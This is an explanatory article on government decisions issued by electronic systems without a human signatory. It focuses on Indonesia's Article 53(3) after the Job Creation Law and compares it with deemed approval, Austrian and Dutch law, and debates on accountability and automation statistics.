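# Government decisions made by electronic systems without a human signatory

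## What an automated administrative decision is

An automated administrative decision, or automated decision, is a government decision on an individual case that a computer system produces without an official examining the case before the decision takes effect. Such decisions typically concern tax assessments, student grants and parking permits. Administrative law developed around decisions that officials make and sign, so a decision without a signatory needs another legal basis. Several legislatures have provided one. In 2020, for example, Indonesia's Job Creation Law inserted Article 53(3) into the Government Administration Law. Under that article, the electronic system itself establishes the decision.

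### The competent official and the signature

An administrative decision is a formal act by which a public authority settles someone's legal position, such as by granting a permit, refusing a benefit or setting a tax. Dutch law defines it as a written decision by an administrative authority that contains "a legal act under public law", as Verboeket and van den Brink explain in *Netherlands* (2026), a survey of Dutch law on automation. A permit is a legal act because it changes someone's rights, unlike a leaflet explaining the parking rules.

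An official can grant or refuse something only if a statute gives that power to the official's office, such as mayor, minister or tax inspector. Only the holder of the office, or someone with authority to act for the holder, may use the power. That person or body is the competent official. This keeps power within the limits the legislature set and allows decisions to be traced up the hierarchy. Article 20 of the Austrian constitution provides that officers run the administration under the direction of the highest executive officers, follow their instructions and answer to their superiors. Zußner (2026), a public lawyer at Graz, concludes in the country report *Austria* that human beings must therefore, at least in principle, exercise administrative powers.

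A signature ties the individual decision to that chain. It identifies the author. It also marks the point at which a draft becomes final, and Austrian procedural law is strict here: without the approval and signature of an authorised person, a written decision is void, "as if it had never been issued" in effect. A complete and perfectly correct draft in the case file grants nothing. Once the official has signed, superiors know who is responsible, and the recipient knows whose act to challenge. (The challenge will normally run against the authority and not against the official personally, but the recipient still needs to know which authority acted, and when.)

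Instead of a handwritten signature, Austrian law accepts an electronic procedure that proves the officer's identity and the document's authenticity. In a 1980 case about a municipal computing centre, the Austrian Constitutional Court held that authorities could use computers to prepare and issue decisions, as long as each decision could be traced back to the will of the responsible body. The official could approve the printouts, or could approve the program in advance if it left the person operating it no discretion. The statutory signature requirement still applied, however, so a statute has to lift it. One does so for automated tax decisions, which count as approved by the competent authority and need no signature.

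Attribution is the legal step by which a system's output counts as the act of an authority. It makes the authority responsible for the decision, so the recipient knows whom to challenge. It is less clear whether attribution replaces everything a signature did, because an official who signs has at least had the chance to read the file.

### One parking permit, three procedures

Suppose a resident applies to the city for a parking permit. An official checks the address and the vehicle, decides to grant the permit and sends the resident a PDF with an electronic signature. This is an electronic-form decision (*Keputusan Berbentuk Elektronis* in Indonesian), which differs from a paper permit only in its medium. Dutch law treats such a document as written because the writing requirement was meant to exclude purely oral decisions.

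If software looks up the address and the vehicle and displays a recommendation, which the official accepts or rejects, it is providing decision support. Rotterdam enforces its parking rules this way, according to *Parking control*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. Camera cars scan parked vehicles, and if the system finds no valid parking right, an employee always checks whether a charge should follow. An official who clicks "approve" several hundred times a day may add very little thought, but formally still makes the decision.

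In the third version, nobody at the city sees the application. Utrecht has granted its basic residents' permit this way since July 2023, according to the Algorithm Register's *Parking permit*. The system follows a decision tree, a fixed sequence of questions in which each answer determines the next step, and then grants the permit, refuses it or puts the applicant on the waiting list. Applications too complicated for the tree go through another process. The Algorithm Register's *Application for visitor parking permit* lists the questions for Haarlem's visitor permit, which dates from 2018: whether the applicant is at least 18, whether the street has paid parking, whether the address already has a permit. An applicant who receives informal care qualifies for more parking credit. Haarlem automated the decision because none of these questions requires anyone to weigh severity or reasonableness.

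Utrecht's staff check random outcomes, but this does not make the procedure decision support, because a permit outside the sample takes effect without any official having looked at it. The city's register entry lists a decision taken "completely independently, without the intervention of an employee" among the risks the city wants to prevent, although most applications for the basic permit are decided this way.

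Where legal definitions exist, they make much the same distinction. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*, compared eleven legal systems and found that most have no statutory definition. The main exception is Spain, whose 2015 law on the public sector covers acts that a public body performs entirely by electronic means, with no civil servant directly involved. German law separates fully automated acts from those that an authority issues with the help of automatic equipment. Everyday academic usage is looser. Ferrari Zumbini's introduction to the same volume, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies* (2026), describes automated decisions as those "made using algorithms and Artificial Intelligence", which would include decisions an official makes with a recommendation on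 the screen. The narrower sense is the relevant one for decisions without a signatory.

Some scholars doubt that any decision fits the narrow category. Hubková (2024), in *EU administrative decision-making delegated to machines*, gives the automatic speeding ticket as a rare example of a decision without human intervention, then reports the counterargument that people still build the tool, choose its data and interpret its output. This is true, but those people make choices about applications in general, and none of them considers whether a particular resident should have a permit. The word "directly" in the Spanish definition captures this difference well enough.

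The opposite doubt is whether a system's output is a decision at all. The Federal Court of Australia held in 2018 that a computer-generated letter was not one, because no "mental process of reaching a conclusion" lay behind it. In 2022, however, a Dutch court accepted a screenshot of a digital notification as a decision. Whether an output counts as a decision has practical consequences. In the Netherlands, for instance, administrative courts hear challenges to individual decisions, while civil courts hear challenges to the use of the system as such.

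### Written rules and learned patterns

Haarlem's decision tree is a rule-based system. People wrote the rules, and programmers turned them into instructions such as "if the applicant is under 18, refuse". In a learned system, developers instead give a program many examples, such as past applications and their outcomes, and the program derives a statistical pattern that it applies to new cases. A learned parking system might estimate how closely an application resembles those that officials granted over the previous ten years. Such a system could work quite well on average, yet the city might be unable to tell a particular resident which condition she failed.

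Most automated decisions today appear to come from rule-based systems, though the evidence is patchy because countries count them differently. Verboeket and van den Brink report that in the Netherlands, rule-based systems without human involvement are mainly used by agencies that issue very large numbers of decisions, such as the tax administration and the student finance agency. Advanced applications of self-learning algorithms are still limited there. Austria automates decisions only where a plain fact, such as the birth of a child or a certain income, leads to a single legal result. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) likewise treat benefits administration as the standard case of what they call hand-coded systems.

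Learned systems are more common in decision support. Austria's employment service uses an algorithm to predict jobseekers' prospects for its counsellors, and Dutch authorities use algorithms to flag possible fraud, which a civil servant then investigates. Swedish authorities do not use AI to make fully automated decisions when exercising public authority, according to Uppsala University's *Complex decisions require human skills* (2025); the closest practice is profiling at the public employment service. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* found a similar mix in 200 government projects, with long-established rule-based systems, selective use of machine learning and little generative AI, although the OECD warns against generalising from its sample.

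This could change. Three surveys of Dutch public bodies found 74 AI applications in 2019, 165 in 2021 and 266 in 2024. Those figures include experiments and tools for tasks like anonymising documents, so they don't measure how many decisions AI makes. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in 2024 that most AI systems in use did not directly affect citizens or businesses.

The difference between rule-based and machine-learning systems affects attribution. An official who approves a rule-based program can know in advance what it will do with any given set of facts. The Austrian ruling of 1980 concerned programs of this kind, and Austrian scholars disagree about whether its reasoning applies to machine learning. One proposal is that the authority should approve each new functional adaptation, as it would a software update. Critics reply that a learning system refines its operation without acquiring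 new functions, so there is no obvious point at which to approve it. Zußner sides with those who think the original authorisation can cover later adaptations, as long as the task remains sufficiently attributable to that authorisation.

Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting written rules can be too complex for anyone to follow, and that a rule that looks neutral can discriminate when applied to real data. Their example is a program that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, and so may deny it to women who took maternity leave.

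### Silence is something else

A person can also obtain a permit without any official examining the application. Under a rule of deemed approval, an application counts as granted if the authority does not reply by a deadline. Indonesian lawyers call this *fiktif positif*, or positive fiction, because the law treats the applicant as having received a favourable decision when none was made. Indonesia previously had the opposite rule. Its 1986 statute on the State Administrative Court, the court that reviews government decisions, equated silence with refusal, and the Government Administration Law of 2014 equated it with approval (Aditya and Al-Fatih, *Redesign of Positive Fictitious Efforts After the Job Creation Law*, 2023). Treating silence as refusal protects the authority's control over its own policy, while treating it as approval protects the applicant's interest in getting an answer within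 a reasonable time.

Deemed approval takes effect when an authority does not answer in time, whereas an automated decision requires the system to compare the application with the requirements and produce a result. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases a statute attributes an outcome to an authority whose officials did nothing. This is particularly true in Indonesia, where the same article contains both rules. If the portal crashes and no answer arrives, the case counts as silence, not as an automated decision.

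Automated decisions and deemed approvals differ most when an applicant does not qualify. Haarlem's decision tree would turn down a seventeen-year-old, but under a rule of deemed approval the same applicant would get the permit if the application lay unopened for long enough, because no person or program would have checked the applicant's age. An automated approval at least implies that the system registered every condition as met, though the data may be false or the program wrong. Deemed approval produces errors wherever there is a backlog, while a faulty rule in a program produces the same error in every case with the same facts.

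An automated decision normally comes with a document or a database entry, but silence produces neither, so the applicant may struggle to prove the approval and a neighbour may not learn of it. France therefore requires the authority to issue a letter of confirmation within two weeks. Time limits for legal remedies depend on the date of the approval, which therefore matters both to the applicant and to third parties (people who did not apply for the decision but are affected by it).

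### Challenging a decision

Someone who disagrees with a decision can usually begin with an administrative objection, a request that the authority or a body above it reconsider the decision. In judicial review, a court examines whether the decision was lawful. In human review, an official who has the power to change an automated decision reconsiders it.

Objection and human review can overlap. In Utrecht and Haarlem, an employee handles every objection, so the objection also serves as the human review. An authority that processed objections with the software that made the original decision would offer objection without human review. The timing of these safeguards also varies. Zußner reads the Austrian constitution as requiring either an opportunity to comment before or during the automated procedure, or a way to suspend it and substitute a human decision. A court hearing afterwards does not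 appear to be enough.

Three questions recur when no official has read the file. The first is who answers for the decision. The usual candidates, according to Rystrøm and colleagues, are the official who relied on the system, the agency that deployed it and the vendor that built it. An automated decision leaves only the agency and the vendor. The second question is whether a person with enough information and authority to change the result can reconsider it. The third is whether a court can control the decision when the only reasoning behind it may be the program's.

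## What Indonesia's Job Creation Law changed

The Job Creation Law inserted Article 53(3) into the Government Administration Law (Law 30 of 2014), which sets the general rules on how officials make, deliver and correct decisions. It also changed the 2014 law's rules on electronic documents, deadlines and officials' failure to respond. Most of the 2014 law stayed the same, including several provisions that only make sense if an official reads the file.

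### From Law 11 of 2020 to Law 6 of 2023

The Job Creation Law, originally Law 11 of 2020, amended many statutes at once to attract investment. The coordinating ministry for economic affairs (Kementerian Koordinator Bidang Perekonomian) promised three million new jobs a year in its brochure, *Booklet UU Cipta Kerja* (2020). Much of the law dealt with business licensing. It brought together licensing provisions from 52 statutes and made the requirements for a business depend on the risk of its activity. Article 175, near the end, amends the Government Administration Law. Aditya and Al-Fatih think the drafters wrote the new Article 53 to fit electronic licensing into the general law, but forgot that many applications don't involve licences and still go through conventional channels.

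The signed law ran to 1,187 pages. According to the newspaper Malang Post, experts and internet users found a series of errors after the official copy went online, and an official replied that the errors were technical and did not change the law's substance. Article 53(5) probably contains one of these errors, and it matters there.

On 25 November 2021 the Constitutional Court declared the law "conditionally unconstitutional" in ruling 91/PUU-XVIII/2020 because of the way parliament had passed it. The law firm ABNR explains in *Indonesian Gov’t Opts for Quick Fix for “Conditionally Unconstitutional” Job Creation Law* that parliament had skipped mandatory steps, including broad public participation. Aritonang, in an article for Oxford Business Group, adds that the rules on lawmaking did not yet recognise the omnibus method, in which one bill amends many statutes.

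The law remained in force, but the Constitutional Court (Mahkamah Konstitusi) gave the legislature two years to repair it. If the legislature missed the deadline, the law would become permanently unconstitutional and the provisions it had replaced would come back into force. Article 53 would then return to its 2014 wording, which gave electronic systems no role. The Court also barred the government from issuing new implementing regulations in the meantime.

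On 30 December 2022 the government issued an emergency regulation, known as a Perppu, instead of restarting the legislative process. A Perppu has the force of a statute but lapses unless parliament approves it at its next session. ABNR found few substantive changes in this one. Most of the amendments corrected errors in citations, numbering and typing, and existing licences and implementing regulations stayed valid. Parliament approved the Perppu, and Presiden Republik Indonesia's *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 6 Tahun 2023* (2023), dated 31 March 2023, made it a law and attached it as an annex.

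JDIH Lampung's official abstract, *Penetapan Peraturan Pemerintah Pengganti Undang-Undang Nomor 2 Tahun 2022 tentang Cipta Kerja* (2023), presents the new law as carrying out the Court's ruling. ABNR had doubted that an emergency regulation could make up for a lack of public participation, and thirteen labour unions challenged the Perppu within weeks. Parliament's information sheet *Putusan Nomor 168/PUU-XXI/2023* summarises a later ruling in which the Court partly upheld a challenge to Law 6 of 2023 itself, but that case concerned the law's employment provisions.

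### Articles 38 and 53 before and after

*Anotasi Undang-Undang Nomor 30 Tahun 2014 tentang Administrasi Pemerintahan* (Norvitasari, Putri and Jasmine, 2022), prepared for parliament, sets the 2014 and 2020 texts side by side. Article 38 covers the form of a decision, and Article 53 covers deadlines and cases where officials do not respond.

| Provision | 2014 text | 2020 text |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 38: may officials issue electronic-form decisions? | Yes | Yes |
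| Art. 38: when must they? | When they issue nothing on paper | When an electronic system designated by the central government processes the decision |
| Art. 38: legal force | Same as paper, from receipt | Same as paper, from receipt |
| Art. 38: paper and electronic versions differ | Paper prevails | No rule, because an electronic decision has no paper version |
| Art. 38: decisions that burden state finances | Paper compulsory | Rule dropped |
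| Art. 53: deadline where no other rule sets one | Ten working days from a complete application | Five working days from a complete application |
| Art. 53: application meets all requirements in an electronic system | No rule | The system establishes the decision |
| Art. 53: authority misses the deadline | Application counts as granted | Application counts as granted |
| Art. 53: what follows | Applicant asks the State Administrative Court to confirm | Court procedure dropped; a presidential regulation is to follow |

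In 2014 the electronic document was a substitute for paper, and the paper version prevailed if the two differed. If the electronic version of a licence allowed 5,000 square metres of storage and the paper version allowed 500, the holder could use 500. Under the official explanation that accompanies the statute, the authority would send the paper original if someone needed to confirm which official was responsible for it. The 2020 explanation of the same paragraph reads only "sufficiently clear" (*cukup jelas*).

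A priority rule is usually unnecessary when a decision exists in only one version. Two electronic records can still conflict, for instance if the licence a company downloaded differs from the entry in the authority's database, and the 2020 text has no rule for that case.

The change for state finances may have larger effects. An authority can now approve a subsidy or a refund without anyone putting the decision on paper, whereas the 2014 rule at least guaranteed that someone had to draw up a document before the money was paid. The rules on recovering money have not changed. If a decision that led to a payment turns out to be invalid, the money must return to the treasury, and the official explanation extends this duty to recipients.

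Article 53(3) removes the official from the decision. When an application goes through an electronic system and meets all the system's requirements, the system "establishes" (*menetapkan*) the decision as a decision of the competent body or official.

Article 52 uses the same verb. It makes a decision valid only if the competent official has established it, the procedure was correct and the content fits the subject. A decision that fails the first condition is invalid, and the law treats its effects as if they had never existed. In 2020 the legislature left Article 52 unchanged but added the closing words of Article 53(3), which attribute the system's output to the competent body or official and so allow the decision to meet the first condition. Critics reply that a system cannot hold public power. Article 53(3) does make the attribution explicit, whereas the Austrian Constitutional Court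 had no explicit attribution to rely on when it ruled on municipal computing in 1980.

Other definitions in the law also predate the change. A decision is still a "written determination" that a government body or official issues, and an electronic-form decision is still one that somebody makes or delivers through electronic media. Neither definition mentions a decision that a system establishes.

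### One warehouse, three routes

Suppose a company wants to open a warehouse and applies for a licence through Online Single Submission (OSS), Indonesia's central electronic system for business licences. The company must provide a business registration, a location and a fire-safety certificate.

If the company meets all three requirements, the system can issue the licence within minutes. The licence takes effect when the company receives it, and there is no paper copy. It counts as a decision of the body that has the power to license warehouses, even if nobody there knows about the company. The company can show the dated licence to a bank or the police, and a neighbour who objects to the lorries can bring a challenge against the licensing body.

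Now suppose the site floods in some years, and the rules require someone to judge whether the drainage is adequate. The application goes to an official, who must first examine the documents under Article 50. The article's official explanation describes quite a demanding examination, which includes weighing evidence in favour of the people concerned, hearing others who are involved, checking the facts on site and questioning witnesses or experts. The official may then grant or refuse the licence, and must give reasons. Because OSS processed the application, the company again receives the result electronically, and the two licences may look identical on the screen. Unless the licence records how it was decided, the company and its neighbours cannot tell whether anyone considered the drainage.

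The third possibility is that nobody answers. Under the 2014 text, the company's application counted as granted after ten working days. The company could then ask the State Administrative Court for a ruling, which the court had to give within 21 working days, and the authority had five more to issue the licence. If the company went to court at once, it could expect a document within 36 working days. Under the 2020 text, the application counts as granted after five working days, by the following Monday, but the company has no further procedure for obtaining a document. The court no longer has a role, and the regulation meant to replace that role is missing.

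Muhammad Adiguna Bimasakti, of the law faculty at Universitas Indonesia, describes the likely consequence in *Legal Protection Against Legal Uncertainty of Tacit Approval* (2024). Someone whose application counts as granted begins the activity in good faith, and the police arrest them for operating without a permit.

Bimasakti also strictly interprets the condition that an application be complete. He treats an application as never having existed if the applicant has not fulfilled a requirement or has applied to a body without the power to decide, so silence does not turn it into an approval. This would limit the risk that unqualified applicants benefit from a backlog. However, if nobody has opened the application, nobody else has checked whether it is complete, and the warehouse company would have to rely on its own opinion.

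The deadline is also uncertain. For a licence such as the warehouse's, ten working days seems a better reading than the five that most commentators give. Article 53(2) sets the five-day limit only where no other provision sets one, and Article 39(6) gives authorities ten working days to grant or refuse a licence unless other legislation provides otherwise. The 2020 law restated both articles, so neither is the newer rule, but Article 39 deals specifically with licences. Before 2020 both periods were ten days, so the overlap made no difference.

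Article 53(4) ties deemed approval to the time limit in Article 53(2), so if the warehouse falls under Article 39 instead, the law, read literally, might not give it deemed approval. Bimasakti uses permits as his example of deemed approval, so he evidently does not read the text so narrowly. But the question matters to a company deciding whether to start moving goods in after a week without a reply.

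### What Article 53(3) leaves open

The official explanation of Article 53, like that of Article 38(2), consists of the words "sufficiently clear". The paragraph itself is one sentence long, and an authority applying it would have to answer several questions on its own.

The law does not list the decisions that qualify. The rule covers any application in any field of government. It also extends to "actions", which the law defines as officials doing or not doing something concrete, although it is hard to see how a licensing portal could carry out an inspection. The text does not expressly exclude decisions that involve discretion. Arguably it does so indirectly, since a system can only register requirements as met if someone has put them into a form it can check, but a programmer can turn almost any open question into a tick box that applicants can be expected to tick, such as "Is the drainage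 adequate?"

It is also unclear which systems can establish decisions. Article 38 refers to systems that the central government has designated, while Article 53(3) refers simply to an electronic system. A city that built its own portal could therefore claim that the portal establishes decisions, even though the duty to issue them electronically would not apply to it. The general definition of an electronic system does not settle this. Presiden Republik Indonesia's *Peraturan Pemerintah tentang Penyelenggaraan Sistem dan Transaksi Elektronik*, the government regulation on electronic systems and transactions, defines it as a set of devices and procedures for preparing, collecting, processing, analysing, storing and sending information, but does not list making decisions as a function.

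Article 53(3) depends on the requirements "in the electronic system", which may differ from those in the law. If the licensing form omitted the fire-safety certificate, a warehouse without one would still meet every requirement in the system, and the system would establish the licence. The content of that licence would be defective under Article 52, so an authority or a court could annul it, but the company would hold a licence until then. The same applies if the form checks only that the applicant has uploaded a file, because an expired certificate or an unrelated photograph would pass that check.

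Aritonang concludes that the amended law lacks the provisions that automatic approval needs. Applications have no uniform format across sectors. The law does not require criteria to be quantifiable so that a system can test them, specify who assesses whether an application has met them, or ensure that the system can process applications without human help. The criticism is fair as applied to the Government Administration Law, although one would expect sector rules, not a general statute, to list the documents for a warehouse application. The general law could have made someone responsible for keeping the system's requirements in line with the legal ones.

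The closest existing provision is Article 49, which requires officials to draw up and publish standard procedures for making decisions. If those procedures had to include the system's rules, applicants and neighbours could compare the rules with the law. But the article dates from 2014, and its drafters presumably had office manuals in mind.

Article 53(3) covers only applications that meet all the requirements, so it lets a system grant the warehouse licence but gives it no basis for refusing one. Utrecht's parking system, by contrast, both grants and refuses permits. In Indonesia, the general rule in Article 50 still applies to applications that fall short, and the body or official must tell the applicant so within five working days. This suggests that a human should handle refusals, which would be a sensible safeguard, though it is doubtful that anyone intended it.

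An application may never get that far, because online forms commonly prevent people from submitting one while a field is empty or an entry is in the wrong format. If the warehouse company has a valid certificate whose number does not fit the field, it cannot complete the form, and it receives no refusal that it could challenge. It may not benefit from the government's silence either, because the deadline begins with a complete application. Aditya and Al-Fatih write that applicants who meet the requirements get an electronic reply at once, but an applicant whom the form wrongly blocks would get only an error message.

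The law's rules for correcting errors are fairly detailed and all date from 2014. Under Article 63, only the official who established a decision may amend it because of a clerical error or new facts, and only within five working days of discovering the reason. No official established the warehouse licence, so one has to rely again on the attribution in Article 53(3) and treat the competent official as its author. This works well enough if the system granted 500 square metres instead of 5,000.

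Article 63 can't be used to correct a mistake that favoured the licence holder, because an amendment may not harm the person named in the decision. The authority would have to revoke or annul the licence for a defect of authority, procedure or substance. The official's superior or a court can also do this. Where a decision threatens environmental damage, state losses or social conflict, the official or the superior can suspend it.

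These rules deal with one decision at a time. A fault in the system's requirements could produce several thousand defective licences before anyone noticed. The authority would then have five working days from the discovery to revoke or annul them, and each would need a new decision that states the legal basis. No provision covers the fault itself, so nobody has a duty to stop the system, look for other affected cases or tell the licence holders. Article 39A, which the Job Creation Law added, does require authorities to supervise licence holders and lets them bring in certified professionals. An inspector might therefore discover that the warehouse has no fire-safety certificate, but only after it has opened.

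### The missing presidential regulation

Article 53(5) provides for a presidential regulation on the form of decisions that count as granted by law. The sources disagree about the cross-reference that determines whether the regulation was also meant to cover automated decisions. The 2020 text refers to paragraph 3, the rule on electronic systems, in the compilation by Norvitasari and colleagues, but to paragraph 4, the rule on silence, in the translation by Aditya and Al-Fatih.

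The compilation is probably right about 2020. It dates from November 2022, before the emergency regulation existed, so its text cannot come from that regulation. Aditya and Al-Fatih submitted their article in February 2023, when a corrected text was available. Renumbering also offers a simple explanation for the error. In 2014 the rule on silence was paragraph 3. The drafters put the new rule on electronic systems there, moved the rule on silence to paragraph 4 and apparently forgot to update the reference.

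There is no such doubt about the later versions. The emergency regulation (Presiden Republik Indonesia, 2022) refers to paragraph 4, and Law 6 of 2023 adopted that regulation as its annex. Even in the 2020 text, the reference to paragraph 3 made little sense, because only paragraph 4 concerns applications that count as granted. Citations of Article 53 also vary, but only because it is point 6 of Article 175 in the 2020 law and point 7 in the later versions.

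Article 53 requires the president to regulate what happens when an agency does not answer an application, but it requires no further rules on decisions made by an electronic system. A regulation that did only what paragraph 5 requires would help the warehouse company that received no answer, but it might not address the system's requirements, refusals or errors at all.

Parliament's compilation lists Presidential Regulation 12 of 2021 as implementing Article 53, but this is poor evidence that anyone has implemented paragraph 5. The regulation amends the rules on government procurement of goods and services, an unlikely place to set the form of a deemed licence. The compilers also list it for all five other provisions that Article 175 changed or added, including the definition of a "standard" and the conditions for using discretion, so they seem to have assigned one regulation to the whole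 of Article 175.

Bimasakti, in an article published on 30 April 2024, and Aritonang both report that the government had not issued the regulation as of that month. The Constitutional Court's ban on new implementing regulations accounts for only thirteen months of the delay, between the ruling and the emergency regulation. It is uncertain whether the president has issued the delayed regulation since April 2024. Business licences such as the warehouse's now also come under Government Regulation 28 of 2025, which has its own provisions on automatic approval.

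Bimasakti proposes that the regulation create an official website where applicants register their deemed approvals and receive a certificate. Under his proposal, the regulation would also specify when an approval takes effect and give applicants a remedy if the website rejects their registration. People harmed by an approval could then challenge the certificate in court. He points to France, where a deemed approval does not need a court's confirmation.

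The certificate would let a company prove its licence to the police. But under Bimasakti's conditions, the website would have to establish that the application was complete and had gone to a body with the power to decide. If software did that checking, a company that received no answer would get a document from a system that had compared its application with a list of requirements, much as under Article 53(3). The same questions would arise about who writes the list and who corrects it.

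## The case for letting the system decide

Supporters of automated decisions argue that officials who examine every application cause delays, treat similar cases differently and can ask for bribes. In Indonesia, they compare Article 53(3) with the procedure applicants faced before 2020. American administrative lawyers defend automation more generally, by comparing the failings of computer systems with those of officials.

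### Delay and unofficial payments in Indonesia

Panjaitan (2022), in *The Legal Impacts and the Government's Efforts to Respond to Electronic State*, argues that the 2014 law gave applicants no legal certainty, because they still needed the State Administrative Court to confirm a deemed approval. Going to court took time and money, and the judges could still refuse. Officials also had a reason to keep the procedure complicated, because a business can't lawfully open without its permit. Panjaitan, who teaches at Bandung Law School, treats it as common knowledge that applications did not move without an unofficial payment.

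Panjaitan sees automatic approval as a remedy for both problems. Applicants get an answer within five working days and pay no court costs. They also never meet an official, and he thinks such meetings create the opportunity for corruption.

His evidence of bribery is uneven. He cites the arrests of two ministers, Edhy Prabowo and Juliari Batubara, as permit cases. Prabowo's case involved export permits, but Batubara's involved contracts for pandemic food aid. He also cites a count of people involved in the anti-corruption commission's cases by 2020, which includes 230 civil servants from the top three ranks and 122 mayors, regents and their deputies. That count covers every kind of corruption, so it does not show how often officials demanded money for the routine licences that a system could issue.

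Panjaitan also confuses automated decisions with deemed approval, since he mostly describes the electronic approval as the result of five days' silence. The two rules affect bribery differently. An official handling a warehouse licence could demand money for processing a complete application, or accept money for overlooking a missing fire-safety certificate. A deadline weakens the demand, because the company can wait, but it makes the second bribe easier, because the official only has to leave the file unopened until the deadline passes. Article 53(3) works against both kinds of bribe, provided that the system checks the certificate. Panjaitan does worry about approvals for incomplete applications, but he answers that the government must check every file within the five days, which would involve an official again.

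### Equal treatment, speed and staff

Two companies with the same documents should get the same answer whichever office handles the application, but in practice they may not. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, cite American data in which the results of disability benefit claims differed markedly between officials. A single program for the whole country would remove that variation. Coglianese and Lai add that correcting an error in one program may be easier than retraining many staff.

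This kind of equality applies only once an application is in the system. The head of Pasirjambu, a sub-district near Bandung, told Panjaitan that public offices there, including those in the villages, had not fully adopted digital technology. Panjaitan reports similar difficulties among smaller companies, especially in remote areas. A large company can presumably complete the online form easily, while a small one may have to pay someone to do it.

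One argument for letting the system decide is speed. Indonesian ministries usually have four layers of management, and a file passes down through all of them to the staff and then back up to the minister, according to *Challenges in Using Automated Decision-Making in Public Administration in Indonesia* (Puspitasari and Wiryantiningsih, 2022). In 2019 President Joko Widodo announced that he would cut the two lower layers, known as echelons III and IV. He also encouraged the use of AI for technical work, administration and data processing.

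Cutting layers of management reduces the number of officials who must review a file, and an automated decision needs none. But if a ministry abolishes management posts before its systems can handle most applications, fewer managers will be left to deal with those the systems can't.

Puspitasari and Wiryantiningsih support giving systems only a limited power to decide, and call for amending the Government Administration Law to create it. They worked from the 2014 text and overlooked Article 53(3), which by then had been in force for eighteen months.

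When an authority is short of staff, the realistic alternative to an automated decision may be a long wait for a human one. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (Coglianese and Lai, The Regulatory Review, 2022) reports that in early 2022 the American tax agency estimated its backlog at up to 35 million returns and was trying to hire as many as 10,000 people to clear it. A taxpayer waiting for a refund gains little from the right to have an official read the return if no official is available.

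### The comparison with human decisions

*Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) answers the common objection that algorithms are opaque and biased by arguing that officials are too. People forget things, get tired and have racial prejudices, and groups of officials suppress disagreement. Nor can anyone inspect an official's reasoning directly. The relevant question is therefore whether a system would do a particular task better than the people who do it now. Coglianese and Lai add that the authority must be able to state the goal precisely, have suitable data and check that the system improves on current practice.

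Some of their evidence is less relevant to permits. They discuss the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Bay of Pigs invasion, which were unusual decisions made under pressure, and they concede that AI would not necessarily have prevented either. They also cite studies of prediction. One estimated that algorithms could reduce jailing in bail cases by up to 42 percent without increasing crime, and another that they could help environmental regulators identify up to 600 percent more violators of water pollution rules. A licensing system mostly compares entries with a list of requirements, which is simpler than predicting crime. If the expiry date in its data is correct, it will not miss an expired certificate because it is late in the day, as an official might.

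In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) call this reasoning the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people. One difficulty is that an average error rate does not show whether the errors are scattered or all fall on people in the same circumstances, as they did in Robodebt, Australia's unlawful scheme for recovering welfare payments. A single program may be easy to correct, but only after someone notices the fault.

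Public distrust of automated decisions is not good evidence that they are worse. According to *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024), people often prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally perform better, meaning that they forecast more accurately or are more successful in reaching a specified goal. An applicant may reasonably want other things too, such as a conversation with someone who can make an exception.

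*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) makes the legal case for automated decisions. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may let agencies make rules only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Courts have accepted principles as vague as "public interest". The paper argues that a machine-learning system easily satisfies this requirement because it needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise.

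They then say why they think giving power to a machine differs from giving it to a private company, which American courts dislike. A company has its own interests, whereas officials set an algorithm's goal and can change the algorithm or switch it off. In their view the algorithm is closer to a measuring instrument. Officials who use a thermometer to determine the best temperature for storing fish have not delegated their power to it.

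The comparison with a thermometer works well for the step in which a system registers that a company has a certificate. It works less well for the next step, issuing a licence, because a thermometer only takes readings. Coglianese and Lehr would answer that officials settled what follows from each reading when they designed the system. This is fairly persuasive if each set of facts has one legal result and the officials approved the rules, but less so if a contractor translated the statute into form fields and nobody at the authority checked them. The argument also concerns American law, and mainly the making of general rules, so it can't settle whether another country's constitution requires a competent official for each decision.

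### How much authorities automate

German tax offices may assess income tax without an official if nothing in the return requires one. The federal government published figures in its answer to members of parliament, *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025).

| German tax administration | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax assessments made fully automatically | 12.9% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
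| Income tax returns filed electronically | 76.6% | 78.8% | 81.1% |
| Tax office staff (full-time equivalents) | 97,603 | 97,350 | 96,901 |
| Unfilled tax office posts | 6,956 | 6,828 | 6,869 |
| IT staff of the states' tax administrations | 4,426 | 4,867 | 4,785 |

Four out of five returns arrive electronically, but only about one in six is processed without an official, so paper is not the main obstacle to automation. The number of unfilled posts hardly changed while automation increased. Automation may have stopped the workload from getting worse, but these figures are not evidence that it solved the staff shortage. The tax administrations also needed more IT staff during this time.

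In Baden-Württemberg the share reached 18 percent in 2025. Members of the state parliament asked about the legal basis because they understood that AI was processing these returns. The finance ministry replied, in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026), that it used no AI for this purpose. A risk management system picks out returns for an official to examine, and the rest go through automatically.

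A small scheme can reach much higher rates of automation. Norway's pension fund for seafarers, Maritim pensjonskasse, handled about 1,400 applications in 2025, and its systems processed 93.2 percent of them automatically. The fund made 300 spot checks and found no errors. If it chose those cases at random from the automated ones, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent. This is the kind of result needed for Coglianese and Lai's test, but the fund gives no comparable figure for decisions by its staff.

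Norway's general benefits system is harder to automate. According to an annex to a committee report of the Norwegian parliament, Stortinget, complex rules can keep the automation rate too low and force the agency to set up manual procedures. The National Insurance Act was drafted when nobody needed to write rules for a computer, and the government has appointed a committee to review it.

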